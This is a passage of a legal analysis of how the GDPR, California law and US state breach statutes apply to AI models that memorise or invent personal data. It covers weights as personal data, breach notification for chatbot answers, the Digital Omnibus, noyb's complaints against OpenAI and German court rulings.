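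Anyone can download the open model and run it without a filter, as often as their hardware allows. With enough automated queries, even an address that the model outputs very rarely would probably appear, although the user would still have to recognise it among the wrong addresses. Hamburg's point about illegal attacks is weak here, because someone running a file that the developer gave away has no safeguard to break. A licence that forbids extraction would not change much either, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as a legal prohibition. The open model is therefore likely to be personal data if someone can extract the address with reasonable effort.

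The developer would then need a lawful basis for publishing it. Nolte and colleagues argue that releasing a model without one would likely amount to a data breach if someone then recovered personal data from it. That seems doubtful for a deliberate release, because a data breach under the GDPR requires a breach of security, but the release could still be unlawful. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies, so erasing the address from its own version would not remove it from those.

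If the filter works, users of the filtered service may be unable to obtain the address by any reasonable means. But the provider holds the weights and can run them without the filter. The EDPB says that an assessment should consider direct access to the model and its unintended disclosure. The weights can therefore be personal data in the provider's hands even if no customer sees an address, and their theft could be a personal data breach. Under the draft guidelines, an organisation whose anonymised data becomes identifiable after a security incident should check whether it has to notify anyone.

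A company that downloads the open model to summarise contracts is a harder case. Under Vischer's test, it probably holds no personal data in the model, because its staff have no reason to ask about the woman. The draft guidelines suggest that it does, since any employee could type her name. *EDPS v SRB* does not settle the question, because Deloitte lacked the list that matched codes to names, whereas the company needs only the model to get information about her.

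### California's answer

California's AB 1008 (2024), in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's general privacy statute. Under the amended Act, personal information can exist in various formats, including compressed and encrypted files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information. Hamburg's argument about tokens would fail under this wording because the test is what a system can output.

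The amendment reaches less in practice than it appears to. The statute excludes much publicly available information, which may cover a large part of what developers collect from the web. Its right to deletion applies to information that a business collected from the consumer, and the woman in the example never gave the chatbot company anything. A memorised address could therefore be personal information inside the model without the person it relates to having a right to make the developer delete it. The amendment is also separate from California's breach notification law, which protects a shorter list of data.

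### Do weights contain copies?

Courts have had to decide a similar question in copyright cases, which is whether a model contains copies of the works used to train it. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of well-known German songs in response to simple prompts, and the court held that the memorised lyrics in the model were themselves reproductions. The judgment was open to appeal when the court announced it.

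The same court reached a similar result in July 2026 in GEMA's case against Suno, which makes an AI music generator. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model with JPEG and MP3 files, which also store content in a compressed and imperfect form. They considered research on extracting training data from models and found that memorisation in the model was an infringement separate from the songs it produced. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that the court ordered Suno to pay damages.

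A week before the OpenAI ruling, the High Court in London ruled the other way in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty, a picture agency, had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. Its remaining argument was that the model was an "infringing copy" imported into the country. The court found that the model did not retain copies of its training material, as a lawyer quoted by Mondaq explains, and rejected the claim. Getty had not argued otherwise, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. Its case was that an infringing copy need not contain an actual copy.

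A judge gave Getty permission to appeal on that point in December 2025 (Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026. The appeal will leave other issues open, according to the title of Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich rulings are more useful for data protection than the London one. The Munich judges inferred from a model's outputs that its weights held the songs, and the EDPB and Nolte and colleagues reason about personal data in a similar way. The London court did not need to test how much anyone could extract. But none of these rulings settles whether weights are personal data, because copyright protects the expression in a work. A model that had retained only a singer's date of birth would not infringe copyright, although that date is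 personal data.

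## When is a model's answer a reportable breach under the GDPR?

A chatbot's answer that gives a real woman's name and phone number contains personal data, even if, as the Hamburg commissioner argues, the model's weights do not. The company running the chatbot processes her data when it generates that answer, perhaps unlawfully. Its duty to report the answer to a supervisory authority depends on whether a "personal data breach", as defined in Article 4(12) of the GDPR, has occurred.

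### The definition, piece by piece

A personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to someone disclosing or accessing it without authorisation. The main guidance is the EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), which sorts breaches by whether the data loses its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Leaks through a model's answer mostly breach confidentiality.

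The GDPR does not define security, but Article 32 requires organisations to take technical and organisational measures that suit the risk. Encryption and access controls are technical measures, and staff training is an organisational one. A breach of security can happen without a hacker, for example when a clerk posts a bank statement to the wrong customer.

The security failure must also lead to the disclosure. Suppose a provider leaves its backup disks unencrypted, and in the same week its chatbot recites someone's address from the training data. The unencrypted disks are a security failure, but they did not cause the disclosure, so they do not make the chatbot's answer a breach.

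The words "accidental or unlawful" cover mistakes as well as crimes. "Unauthorised" is harder to apply to a chatbot. An employer decides who may open the payroll folder, so it is usually clear whether someone who opened it had permission. A public chatbot answers anybody, and its provider keeps no list of facts the chatbot may reveal. The provider has authorised it to answer questions in general without considering this woman's address.

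### Breaches and violations

A company that sells its customer list to an advertiser without a lawful basis violates the GDPR but has no breach to report, because it shared the list deliberately and its security did not fail. One sentence in the EDPB's guidelines blurs this distinction by describing unlawful processing as including any processing that violates the GDPR. Read alone, that sentence would make almost every violation a breach. This reading is hard to reconcile with the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach, which starts with a breach of security.

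A company can also suffer a breach without violating the GDPR. In 2019 hackers took data on more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax authority and published it online. The Court of Justice ruled in *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023) that such a disclosure does not by itself prove that the authority's security measures were inadequate, but that the controller has to prove they were appropriate. Reporting a breach is therefore not an admission of guilt, though it may well prompt a regulator to ask for that proof.

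### What the company has to do

Article 32 applies even if no breach has occurred. The security measures it requires depend on the state of the art, the cost, and how likely and severe the harm would be. Organisations must also regularly test whether their measures work. For a chatbot provider, this could reasonably include trying to extract personal data from its own model.

Article 33(1) requires the controller to notify the supervisory authority of a breach unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The controller must do this without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. The notice must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records it affected, the likely consequences and the controller's response. The controller can send these details in stages, but must give reasons if it notifies the authority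 after 72 hours.

If the breach is likely to cause a high risk to the people affected, Article 34 requires the controller to tell them as well. The controller is exempt if encryption made the data unreadable to whoever obtained it, or if later steps removed the high risk. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, the controller can make a public announcement instead. Chatbot providers often have no contact details for the people in their training text, so they might rely on this last exception. They will have trouble doing so when the model's answer included the affected person's phone number.

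The EDPB assesses risk using factors such as how sensitive the data is, how easily it identifies someone, who received it and how many people it concerns. A small leak can still be serious. The EDPB gives the example of disclosing an address, which seldom causes much harm but could have severe consequences if a birth parent learns where the adoptive parents live.

Article 33(5) requires the controller to keep an internal record of the facts, effects and remedy for every breach, including those it does not report. An authority can ask to see this record, so a company that decides against reporting should expect to defend that decision.

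The maximum fine for violating Articles 32 to 34 is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For violating the GDPR's basic principles, it is €20 million or 4%. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the limits would be €100 million and €200 million. The same leak can fall under both because Article 32 and the basic principles in Article 5 both require data to be kept secure.

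A company established in the EU usually reports a cross-border breach to one lead authority. A company with no EU establishment must notify the authority in every member state where affected people live, as Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Version 2 of Guidelines on personal data breach notification under GDPR* explains. Appointing a representative in one member state does not change this. A small American chatbot company with no EU establishment could therefore have to notify more than twenty authorities of a single breach.

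### The stranger's diagnosis and the payroll file

The disclosure of the stranger's diagnosis is a breach on any reading of the GDPR. A fault in the provider's software let a user see a conversation from another account without permission. This closely resembles one of the EDPB's examples, in which a bank customer phones to report receiving somebody else's statement. The bank investigates for up to a day, confirms the mistake, checks whether a wider flaw has affected other customers and notifies the authority.

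A chatbot provider would have to make the same checks, since a fault that mixed up two accounts may have affected thousands. It would probably also have to tell the person whose diagnosis leaked, because the conversation contained health data with a name attached and the provider knows little about the user who read it.

The payroll disclosure also meets the definition, assuming the employer falls under the GDPR. The employee saw his colleagues' salaries, which the employer did not want him to see. The folder may have been properly locked, but the assistant had broader access than he did and passed the file on. Or someone may have left the folder open to all staff years ago, and nobody noticed until the assistant's search made the file easy to find. Access controls failed in both cases. If the folder was open for years, the employer also has to find out who else read the file.

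Whether the employer must report the leak is less clear. The EDPB accepts that an organisation can sometimes trust a mistaken recipient, such as another department, to delete the data and not misuse it. If the employee reports the file at once and deletes it, the remaining risk may be so low that the employer only has to record the breach. But social security numbers are useful for identity theft, so the employer should have good evidence that it can trust the employee. If the assistant's supplier acts as a processor and finds the leak, it must tell the employer.

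### The recited address

In the first example, a chatbot gives out a woman's phone number and home address from its training data. The provider can argue that no security measure failed, because it trained the model on public web pages and built it to answer questions, and nobody got around a password or reached a closed part of the system. On this view, the woman's complaint is about whether the provider had a lawful basis for using her details, and about her rights to object to that use and to have the details erased. Search engine operators do not report a breach each time someone finds a page with an address on it. If any unwanted disclosure were a breach, the words "breach of security" would add nothing to the definition.

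There may have been a security failure even if the model worked as built. The software that displayed a stranger's diagnosis also ran as written, and people call that a fault because the company did not want the result. The same may be true of the model's disclosure of the address. Article 32 names unauthorised disclosure as one of the risks that security measures must address. Researchers showed in 2021 that language models can reproduce contact details, and providers can reduce the risk by, for example, removing duplicates from the training text or filtering answers. A provider that did none of this may have had inadequate security even though nothing it installed broke down.

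Under the Bulgarian ruling, the woman cannot prove this from the answer alone. But the provider would have to prove that its measures were appropriate, probably by showing what it tested and what it filtered.

The case for a breach is stronger if the provider had tried to prevent such answers. Suppose it had trained the chatbot to refuse requests for private addresses and added an output filter, and both of these confidentiality measures failed. The case would be stronger still if the user had needed a trick prompt to get past them, because he would have gained access that the provider had tried to deny.

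A provider with no safeguards has none that could fail in this way. It would be odd if this spared it from reporting an answer that a more careful provider would have to report. An authority could avoid this result by also treating the absence of a measure required by Article 32 as a breach of security. This reading seems more sensible, although it makes unlawful processing harder to distinguish from a breach.

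No supervisory authority appears to have published a decision on when a model's answer is a reportable breach. The EDPB adopted its current breach notification guidelines in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, but their examples involve incidents such as lost USB sticks and ransomware. The ChatGPT incident of the same month also offers little guidance, because it involved a software fault that showed users other people's chat titles and payment details.

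If reciting the address is a breach, the provider must still consider the risk. The EDPB suggests that a company may not have to report disclosing data that is already public, if doing so poses no likely risk. This helps a provider whose model learned the address from a web page. But the page may have disappeared years ago, and a chatbot that supplies an address on request is easier to use than an old listing. The woman might also have moved away from a violent former partner. The provider usually doesn't know this or why the user asked. Since Article 33 makes reporting the default, such doubts should count in favour of reporting.

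### When does the provider know?

The 72 hours begin when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB takes this to mean having a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a tip from a customer, journalist or anyone else, the controller may investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin, but it has to start investigating promptly. If someone sends clear evidence, such as a stranger's data that reached them by mistake, the controller is aware straight away.

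A screenshot of a stranger's diagnosis comes close to clear evidence. A screenshot of a model giving out a phone number is weaker evidence, because the provider has to establish that the model produced the number and that it belongs to the woman. The provider's logs may contain the conversation and any web search, and she can confirm the number. Asking the model again is a poor test, because a model that rarely gives out the number will probably not do so in ten tries. A provider that closes the complaint because nobody could reproduce the answer has not shown that the answer never appeared.

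Reports from outside researchers can also start the notification period. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 in December 2020 for notifying a breach late and documenting it poorly, according to CookieLawInfo. A bug in Twitter's Android app had made some users' private posts public. A researcher reported it on 26 December 2018 through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Twitter notified the commission on 8 January 2019. The commission decided that the Irish company responsible for the data should have been aware of the breach by 3 January at the latest, when its American parent assessed the bug as a possible breach. A chatbot provider whose support team waits a week to escalate a complaint could face a similar finding.

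A researcher may send a controller hundreds of extracted phone numbers at once. The EDPB lets a controller combine similar breaches into one notice if they involve the same type of data, happened in the same way and occurred over a fairly short time. Memorised contact details from one model might qualify, though the time condition is hard to apply to a model that has been in use for a year.

A provider whose tests show that its model discloses personal data at a low but steady rate could be practically certain that leaks have happened without knowing of any particular one. The guidelines do not address this. A notice that identified no incident would give the authority little to investigate, but knowledge of the rate could matter under Article 32, because the provider would know that its measures let some personal data through. A provider might prefer not to measure the rate, but its duty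 to test its security counts against that choice.

### Chats that users shared by link

In July 2025 Fast Company reported that Google had indexed nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations. Users had created links to these chats and ticked a box to make them discoverable. Smaller text beneath the box explained that the chats could appear in web searches. OpenAI withdrew the option soon afterwards. 404 Media then reported that a researcher had collected nearly 100,000 shared chats. In August, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Pressing Grok's share button also put a chat on a public web page, but according to Forbes, users got no warning that search engines might list it.

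The ChatGPT chats are probably not a breach of the users' own data, because someone who ticks a box marked "discoverable" has authorised publication and the software worked as described. Many users evidently misunderstood what they were agreeing to, which raises questions about whether OpenAI informed them properly and designed the option well. Article 25 of the GDPR requires that systems, by default, do not make personal data accessible to an indefinite number of people without the person's intervention. OpenAI can point to the tick box as that intervention, whereas xAI can point only to the share button.

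A Grok user who sent a link to one friend had agreed to let that friend read the chat. Anyone else with the link could read it too, so xAI could argue that there was no access control to fail. But a long, unguessable web address does limit who finds a page, and a website's operator can ask search engines not to list its pages. If users reasonably understood that only people with the link would see the chat, letting search engines index it removed the only protection they had. This makes the Grok case closer to an unauthorised disclosure, though an authority might treat it as a design failure under Article 25 instead.

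Neither argument covers other people mentioned in the chats. A user who asks for advice about her sister's illness and then shares the chat cannot authorise publication on her sister's behalf. The sister has the same complaint whether or not the user ticked a box. But this does not mean the provider's security failed, since a person who emails a friend about her sister's illness also discloses it, and the email service is not at fault.

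### The Digital Omnibus

The rules on reporting breaches may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and several other EU laws. The Commission's plan includes a longer reporting deadline and a focus on riskier breaches, according to the official summary in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. The Council of the EU, which represents the governments of the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council has kept both changes but wants companies to report to a different place.

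| | GDPR today | Commission proposal | Council position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaches to report to the authority | All, unless a risk is unlikely | Those likely to cause a high risk | Those likely to cause a high risk |
| Deadline after awareness | 72 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours |
| Where to report | Supervisory authority | One entry point for the whole EU | One entry point in each country |

Companies would also use the entry points to file reports required by other EU laws, such as the cybersecurity directive NIS 2. The Council prefers national portals because member states' laws differ, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council would also add a central information point at EU level, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026).

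The extra day matters less for chatbots than raising the threshold to high risk. Hickman, a lawyer quoted by White & Case (2026), welcomes the extra day but expects it to make little difference, since companies would still send a brief first report and fill in the details later. Under the higher threshold, companies would no longer have to tell authorities about breaches that pose some risk but not a high one. Leaks through a model's answer may often fall in that range because each concerns one or a few people. The stranger's diagnosis would probably still need reporting, but the payroll file might not. A provider that considered the recited address a breach could decide on its own that the risk to the woman wasn't high.

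Companies would still have to record such breaches. A June draft of the Council of the EU's position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), keeps this duty and also requires an individual risk assessment. An authority could find the model's answer in the provider's record, but only if it had some reason to look. With fewer reports, it would also know less about how often chatbots leak personal data.

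The draft may eventually reduce the uncertainty about what counts as high risk. The Commission wanted the EDPB to propose a list of high-risk circumstances for the Commission to adopt. Under the June draft, the EDPB would publish the list itself, along with a list of circumstances that do not create a high risk, within nine months after the law starts to apply. Either list could mention chatbot answers, but neither would settle whether an answer is a breach.

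The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, supported both the higher threshold and the longer deadline in a joint opinion of February 2026, according to the conference slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The European consumer organisation BEUC is more cautious. In *Protecting EU data and privacy rights in the Digital Omnibus*, it backs a single entry point provided that reporting requirements are not reduced. Both the Commission's and the Council's proposals seem to fail that condition.

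Another part of the package could affect the argument about recited data. It would let developers keep traces of sensitive data, such as health information, that end up in a model by accident. A developer that finds such data would have to remove it unless this is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort. In that case, the June draft requires the developer to protect the data effectively from being "used to produce outputs". KIberblick describes a similar duty in the October position. If a chatbot then recited someone's diagnosis from its training data, the developer could hardly argue that it had no duty to keep the diagnosis out of answers. The woman in the first example would not benefit, because a phone number is not sensitive data in this legal sense.

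The Council would also confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train AI on personal data without consent, subject to a right to object. It left the definition of personal data unchanged. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Stroebele Romero, 2026) reports that Spain, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia had objected to the training rule during the negotiations. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the final position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026).

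The European Parliament had not agreed on a position by early December 2026. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report in June that largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on individual rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Other members responded with more than 1,500 amendments. The two lead negotiators also disagree, with Stroebele Romero quoting the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as rejecting any compromise on data protection and the conservative Aura Salla as calling for real deregulation. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027 and cannot begin negotiating a final text with the Council and the Commission until it does. In the meantime, the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold remain in force.

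## What does the GDPR require when an answer about a person is false or unwanted?

The man in the false-crime example can rely on the GDPR's rules on legal bases, accuracy and individual rights, which apply even without a breach. He has no leaked file to complain about, because no document ever contained the accusation.

### Duties that need no breach

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. A chatbot provider can't ask everyone named on the web for consent, so it will usually rely on legitimate interests. It must then have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh it. An answer about the career of a well-known chief executive may well meet these conditions. Giving a stranger the home address of a woman who has never used the chatbot is much harder to justify. A false accusation probably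 serves no legitimate interest at all.

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay, taking into account the purpose of the processing. Because this duty requires reasonable effort, one false answer does not automatically violate it. A provider that does nothing after the man reports the answer is in a much weaker position.

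People can also exercise rights of their own. The company normally has a month to respond, or up to three for complex requests.

| Right | What it offers | The recited address | The false crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access (Article 15) | A copy of the data and any available information about its source | May show where the provider found her address | May show what the chatbot has told people about him |
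| Rectification (Article 16) | Correction of inaccurate data | Helps only if the address is wrong or outdated | Fits his complaint best |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for example of unlawfully processed data | Could remove the address | Could remove the accusation from saved chats |
| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on legitimate interests, unless the company has compelling grounds to continue | Works even though the address is correct | Could stop answers about him altogether |

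### Is an invented crime personal data?

*When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Meyerdierks and Jansen, October 2026), an analysis for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, argues that an invented statement about an identifiable person may or may not be personal data, depending on whether it appears factual or fictional.

That works well for clear cases. If a user asks for a detective story in which his neighbour is the murderer, he would not take the result for a report. In the false-crime example, the user asked about a real man and got a plain statement, which would be personal data even though it is false. But someone who receives the detective story without the request may well believe it, especially if it reads like a newspaper article.

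Fiction about a real person can also fall under the GDPR. In March 2026 the Amsterdam District Court (2026) considered a video of a real man undressing, which xAI's Grok made from a photograph of him. The court provisionally found a violation of his GDPR rights, and its reasoning did not depend on anyone believing the scene had happened. The defendants did not dispute that Grok processed his personal data, and the photograph was personal data before Grok altered it. A full name typed into a chatbot is often personal data too. A fictional answer may therefore need a legal basis even if the duty of accuracy does not apply to it.

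### noyb's two complaints

In April 2024 the Austrian privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint against OpenAI on behalf of an unnamed public figure. noyb's founder, Max Schrems, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant. ChatGPT had given a wrong date of birth for him. When he asked for a correction, OpenAI replied that this was technically impossible and offered to filter or block the data on certain prompts, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. noyb also complained that OpenAI had not disclosed which data led to the false date or where that data came from.

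GPT-4o gave Vischer several different birthdays for Schrems, so there may have been no single wrong date to correct. A filter for one of them would let the others through. Blocking every answer that contains his name would work better but would also suppress true statements about a public figure.

noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a timeline of the case, records that Austria's authority attempted a settlement in May 2024. OpenAI answered the access request in June, but noyb thought the answer incomplete. The case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) assigned it to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in December 2025.

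The second case is much closer to the false-crime example. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record or public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him, ChatGPT answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. When Holmen complained to OpenAI, he got a template reply.

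noyb asked Norway's data protection authority to order OpenAI to delete the defamatory output and fine-tune its model to produce accurate results about him. It also requested a temporary restriction on processing his data, and suggested a fine. It argued that Norway could decide the case itself because OpenAI's Dublin office mainly handled sales, while the decisions about ChatGPT were made in the United States. By June 2025, however, the DPC had taken over as lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

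The Decoder, a technology news site, could not reproduce the story with ChatGPT or four other chatbots. It had no access to Holmen's full chat history, so it couldn't rule out that earlier prompts had influenced the answer. noyb says that ChatGPT's memory function was off and that the answer could be reconstructed in other accounts, but it has not shared evidence of the reconstruction. The Decoder's failed attempts do not disprove Holmen's account, but they suggest that an authority would find it hard to check whether a correction has worked.

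ChatGPT has since gained web search and no longer calls Holmen a murderer, but noyb maintains that the false information remains in the system, as Dawn (2025) reports. The saved conversation did remain, and OpenAI can delete it. It is doubtful that the weights contain the story if nobody ever wrote it down. The model may have combined a few true details with patterns from crime reporting. Sometimes a false answer is more directly linked to true information. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, from heise online, describes an earlier case in which a chatbot presented a German court reporter as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered.

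The fine-tuning that noyb wants could make the false answer less likely, but when Nolte and colleagues edited a fact in a model, the original version came back when they reworded the question. OpenAI would also need correct information about Holmen to train on, so the remedy could put more of a private man's data into the model. He might prefer that the model produce no information about him. Name blocking might achieve this, as might unlearning (changing a model so that it no longer produces certain information).

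### Can a warning make up for a false answer?

OpenAI warns users that ChatGPT can make mistakes. The company's defenders can use the words "having regard to the purpose" to argue that a language model produces probable text and that its purpose is to write, not to keep records about people. On this view, if users know this, a false sentence is a poor guess rather than an inaccurate record, just as a weather forecast is not a false record when the predicted rain doesn't fall.

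In May 2024, a taskforce of data protection authorities, set up by the EDPB to coordinate their investigations of ChatGPT, accepted part of this reasoning. *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a summary by the law firm William Fry, describes the taskforce's report as containing the EDPB's preliminary views. The taskforce distinguished the data that goes into ChatGPT from the answers that come out, and noted that the training is not necessarily meant to provide accurate information. But it also thought that users were likely to take the answers as fact, including those about individuals. It concluded that warnings help to prevent misunderstandings but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle" (quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*).

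Global Relay's *EU taskforce reports on tackling ChatGPT privacy challenges* reports that, in the taskforce's view, providers must still tell users explicitly that the text may be biased or made up. The taskforce also noted that OpenAI steers people towards erasure when correction is not feasible. According to The Decoder, it added that technical impossibility does not justify breaking the law. National investigations were still running at the time. The findings, which a Reuters report in ThePrint describes as a "common denominator" among the authorities, carry weight but do not bind any court.

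The taskforce's argument is stronger for a general-purpose chatbot. The relevant purpose is the one for which the company offers the service, and people use ChatGPT to find things out. The weather comparison also fails, because a forecast comes with a probability, whereas the answer about Holmen stated a conviction and a sentence as fact. The defence would be stronger for a tool that only writes fiction.

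It is less clear what a provider must do beyond warning people. In its complaint, noyb quickly concludes from the false output that there was a violation, although the GDPR requires only reasonable steps. Jeff Watkins, a technology executive, told ITPro that fixing individual errors is like "playing whack-a-mole with a probability engine". A provider could still take general steps, such as training the model to say that it doesn't know a private person, or checking accusations of crime against a source before displaying them. An authority could reasonably expect a provider to take more care to avoid inventing a murder conviction than to avoid getting a birthday wrong.

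### What courts have made of false statements

German courts have dealt with the same defence under other laws. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court ordered xAI to stop spreading a false statement about the campaigning association Campact, which Grok's account had posted on X. Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)* explains that the court treated the post as a factual claim and thought it irrelevant that an AI had written it. Grok had described its statements as based on facts, so users might trust them more. xAI had to prove the statement was true but offered no evidence. The case was based on personality rights, which protect a person's or organisation's reputation in German law.

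In May 2026, a Munich court considered the question of warnings in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. An overview had associated two publishing companies with subscription scams. LG München I (2026) found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the dubious firms named in the summary, so it treated the summary as Google's own statement and issued an injunction. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, observes that the court applied an unusual theory of liability to an ordinary falsehood.

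Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a false statement does not become lawful because readers could disprove it, and that the summaries would lose much of their value if everyone had to check every link. They were open to the idea that Google had to check a statement only after a complaint. But the publishers complained on 2 February, and a similar summary appeared eight days later. Google plans to appeal, according to ASIS International.

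The Munich court set the GDPR aside only because the claimants were companies, and it noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law. A person falsely accused of a crime could therefore base a claim on the GDPR. Google had also argued that it was not the controller of the data in its summaries, but that is hard to maintain if the summaries are Google's own statements. The court did not decide what Article 5(1)(d) requires, but its answer to the argument about checking would apply equally in a GDPR case.

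False statements about people can also be flattering. On 12 May 2026, a court in Hamm held a company responsible under unfair competition law because its chatbot had wrongly described doctors as medical specialists, the law firm CMS reports. According to the judgment, published by the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the company had already fixed the problem after a warning letter. It switched the chatbot off, then instructed it to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for "specialist" and added a filter that removed the word from answers. This was practical for one word in one company's chatbot, but nobody could list in advance every false statement ChatGPT might make about millions of people. A provider can still add a filter once someone complains.

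### What one access request achieved

Another complaint against OpenAI shows how little the rights of access and objection may achieve in practice. In June 2023 someone asked the company for, among other things, a copy of all their personal data used in training and the names of the third parties that had supplied it. They were dissatisfied with the response and complained to the Dutch authority in October. The complaint reached Ireland's Data Protection Commission in April 2024, and the Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes what followed.

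OpenAI sent the person a copy of the data it held and explained that it trains on publicly available information from the internet. It could not provide everything about them in the training data, because that data is not organised by person and has no index like a search engine's. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, once the person had verified it, but it searched for theirs and found nothing. OpenAI also promised to filter their verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account.

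A search for an email address misses any page that mentions someone only by name. If Holmen had made the same request, he would have learned nothing about the murder story from an empty result. The promised filter also does not change existing models, and it can hardly catch a page that contains none of the verified details. Still, identifying a person by name is difficult for OpenAI because a common name may belong to thousands of people. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller that cannot identify someone in its data need not collect more information just to answer a request, though the person can supply details that make identification possible.

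The DPC asked the complainant to say if they were still unhappy. They did not reply, so the DPC treated the complaint as resolved and withdrawn. It closed the case in May 2025, almost two years after the original request, and made no finding that an email search satisfies the right of access.

A provider could offer more in response to an access request. VISCHER's *The right of access to large language models* (2024) suggests running prompts about the person, which Nolte and colleagues also propose, and searching the logs of past prompts and answers for the person's data. A provider could also explain which of the person's data was in the training set, or at least where the training data came from, and OpenAI's response came closest to this. VISCHER considers the log search closest to the purpose of the right of access, because it reveals data that the company has processed. It would also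 help a falsely accused man most, since he could learn whether the accusation had appeared in answers to other people. But the logs contain other people's conversations, so the provider would have to remove their details first, and it can't find answers that it no longer stores. Running new prompts can miss an accusation that appears only rarely in the model's answers. VISCHER also argues that invented data exists only in the output, which would put it outside an access request about the model itself.

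The Data Protection Commission's recent public work has concentrated on training. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), a September report on voluntary consultations with technology companies, has chapters on the legal basis for AI and the right to object but none on accuracy. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on 4 December, reminded people that they can opt out of AI training and announced that several companies had agreed not to train on private communications. An opt-out can keep someone's messages out of a future model, but it would not have helped Holmen if the model made up the murders.

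## Do US state breach laws cover a leak through a model's answer?

US state breach laws cover only a short list of data types, whereas the GDPR protects any information about an identifiable person. A leak that raises hard questions in Europe, such as the recited address, can therefore fall outside the state laws whether or not security failed. Every state's list includes social security numbers, but a company whose chatbot reveals one can still make several arguments that it doesn't have to notify anyone.

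### What the statutes have in common

California's statute, Civil Code section 1798.82, follows the usual pattern. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces the text in force since January 2026. The statute protects a person's last name and first name or initial when combined with at least one listed item. The listed items include social security numbers, driver's licence and passport numbers, medical and health insurance information, genetic data, and bank or card numbers with any code needed to use them. A username or email address with its password also counts, even without a name.

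A breach occurs when someone acquires computerised data without authorisation and this compromises the security, confidentiality or integrity of personal information that the business maintains. This definition excludes a paper payroll list left on a train, but the same list in a chatbot's answer is computerised data.

The statute also has exceptions. A company need not report the loss of encrypted data unless someone may also have obtained the key. The statute does not protect information that government bodies have lawfully made public from their records. An employee who acquires personal information in good faith, for the company's purposes, does not cause a breach, provided nobody later uses or discloses it without authorisation.

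New York and Texas have similar rules, set out in the New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) and the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | Acquisition | Access or acquisition | Acquisition |
| When health information counts | With a name | With anything that identifies the person | Whenever it identifies the person |
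| Deadline for telling people | 30 days after discovery | 30 days after discovery | 60 days after determining that a breach occurred |
| Which authorities to tell | Attorney general, if more than 500 residents receive notice | Attorney general, Department of State and state police, however few residents are affected | Attorney general, if at least 250 residents are affected |
| Harm test | None | Only for some inadvertent disclosures | None |

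California had no fixed deadline for breach notices before 2026. About thirty other states have a comparable standard that requires notice without unreasonable delay, according to Pillsbury's *California Data Breach Notification Requirements*.

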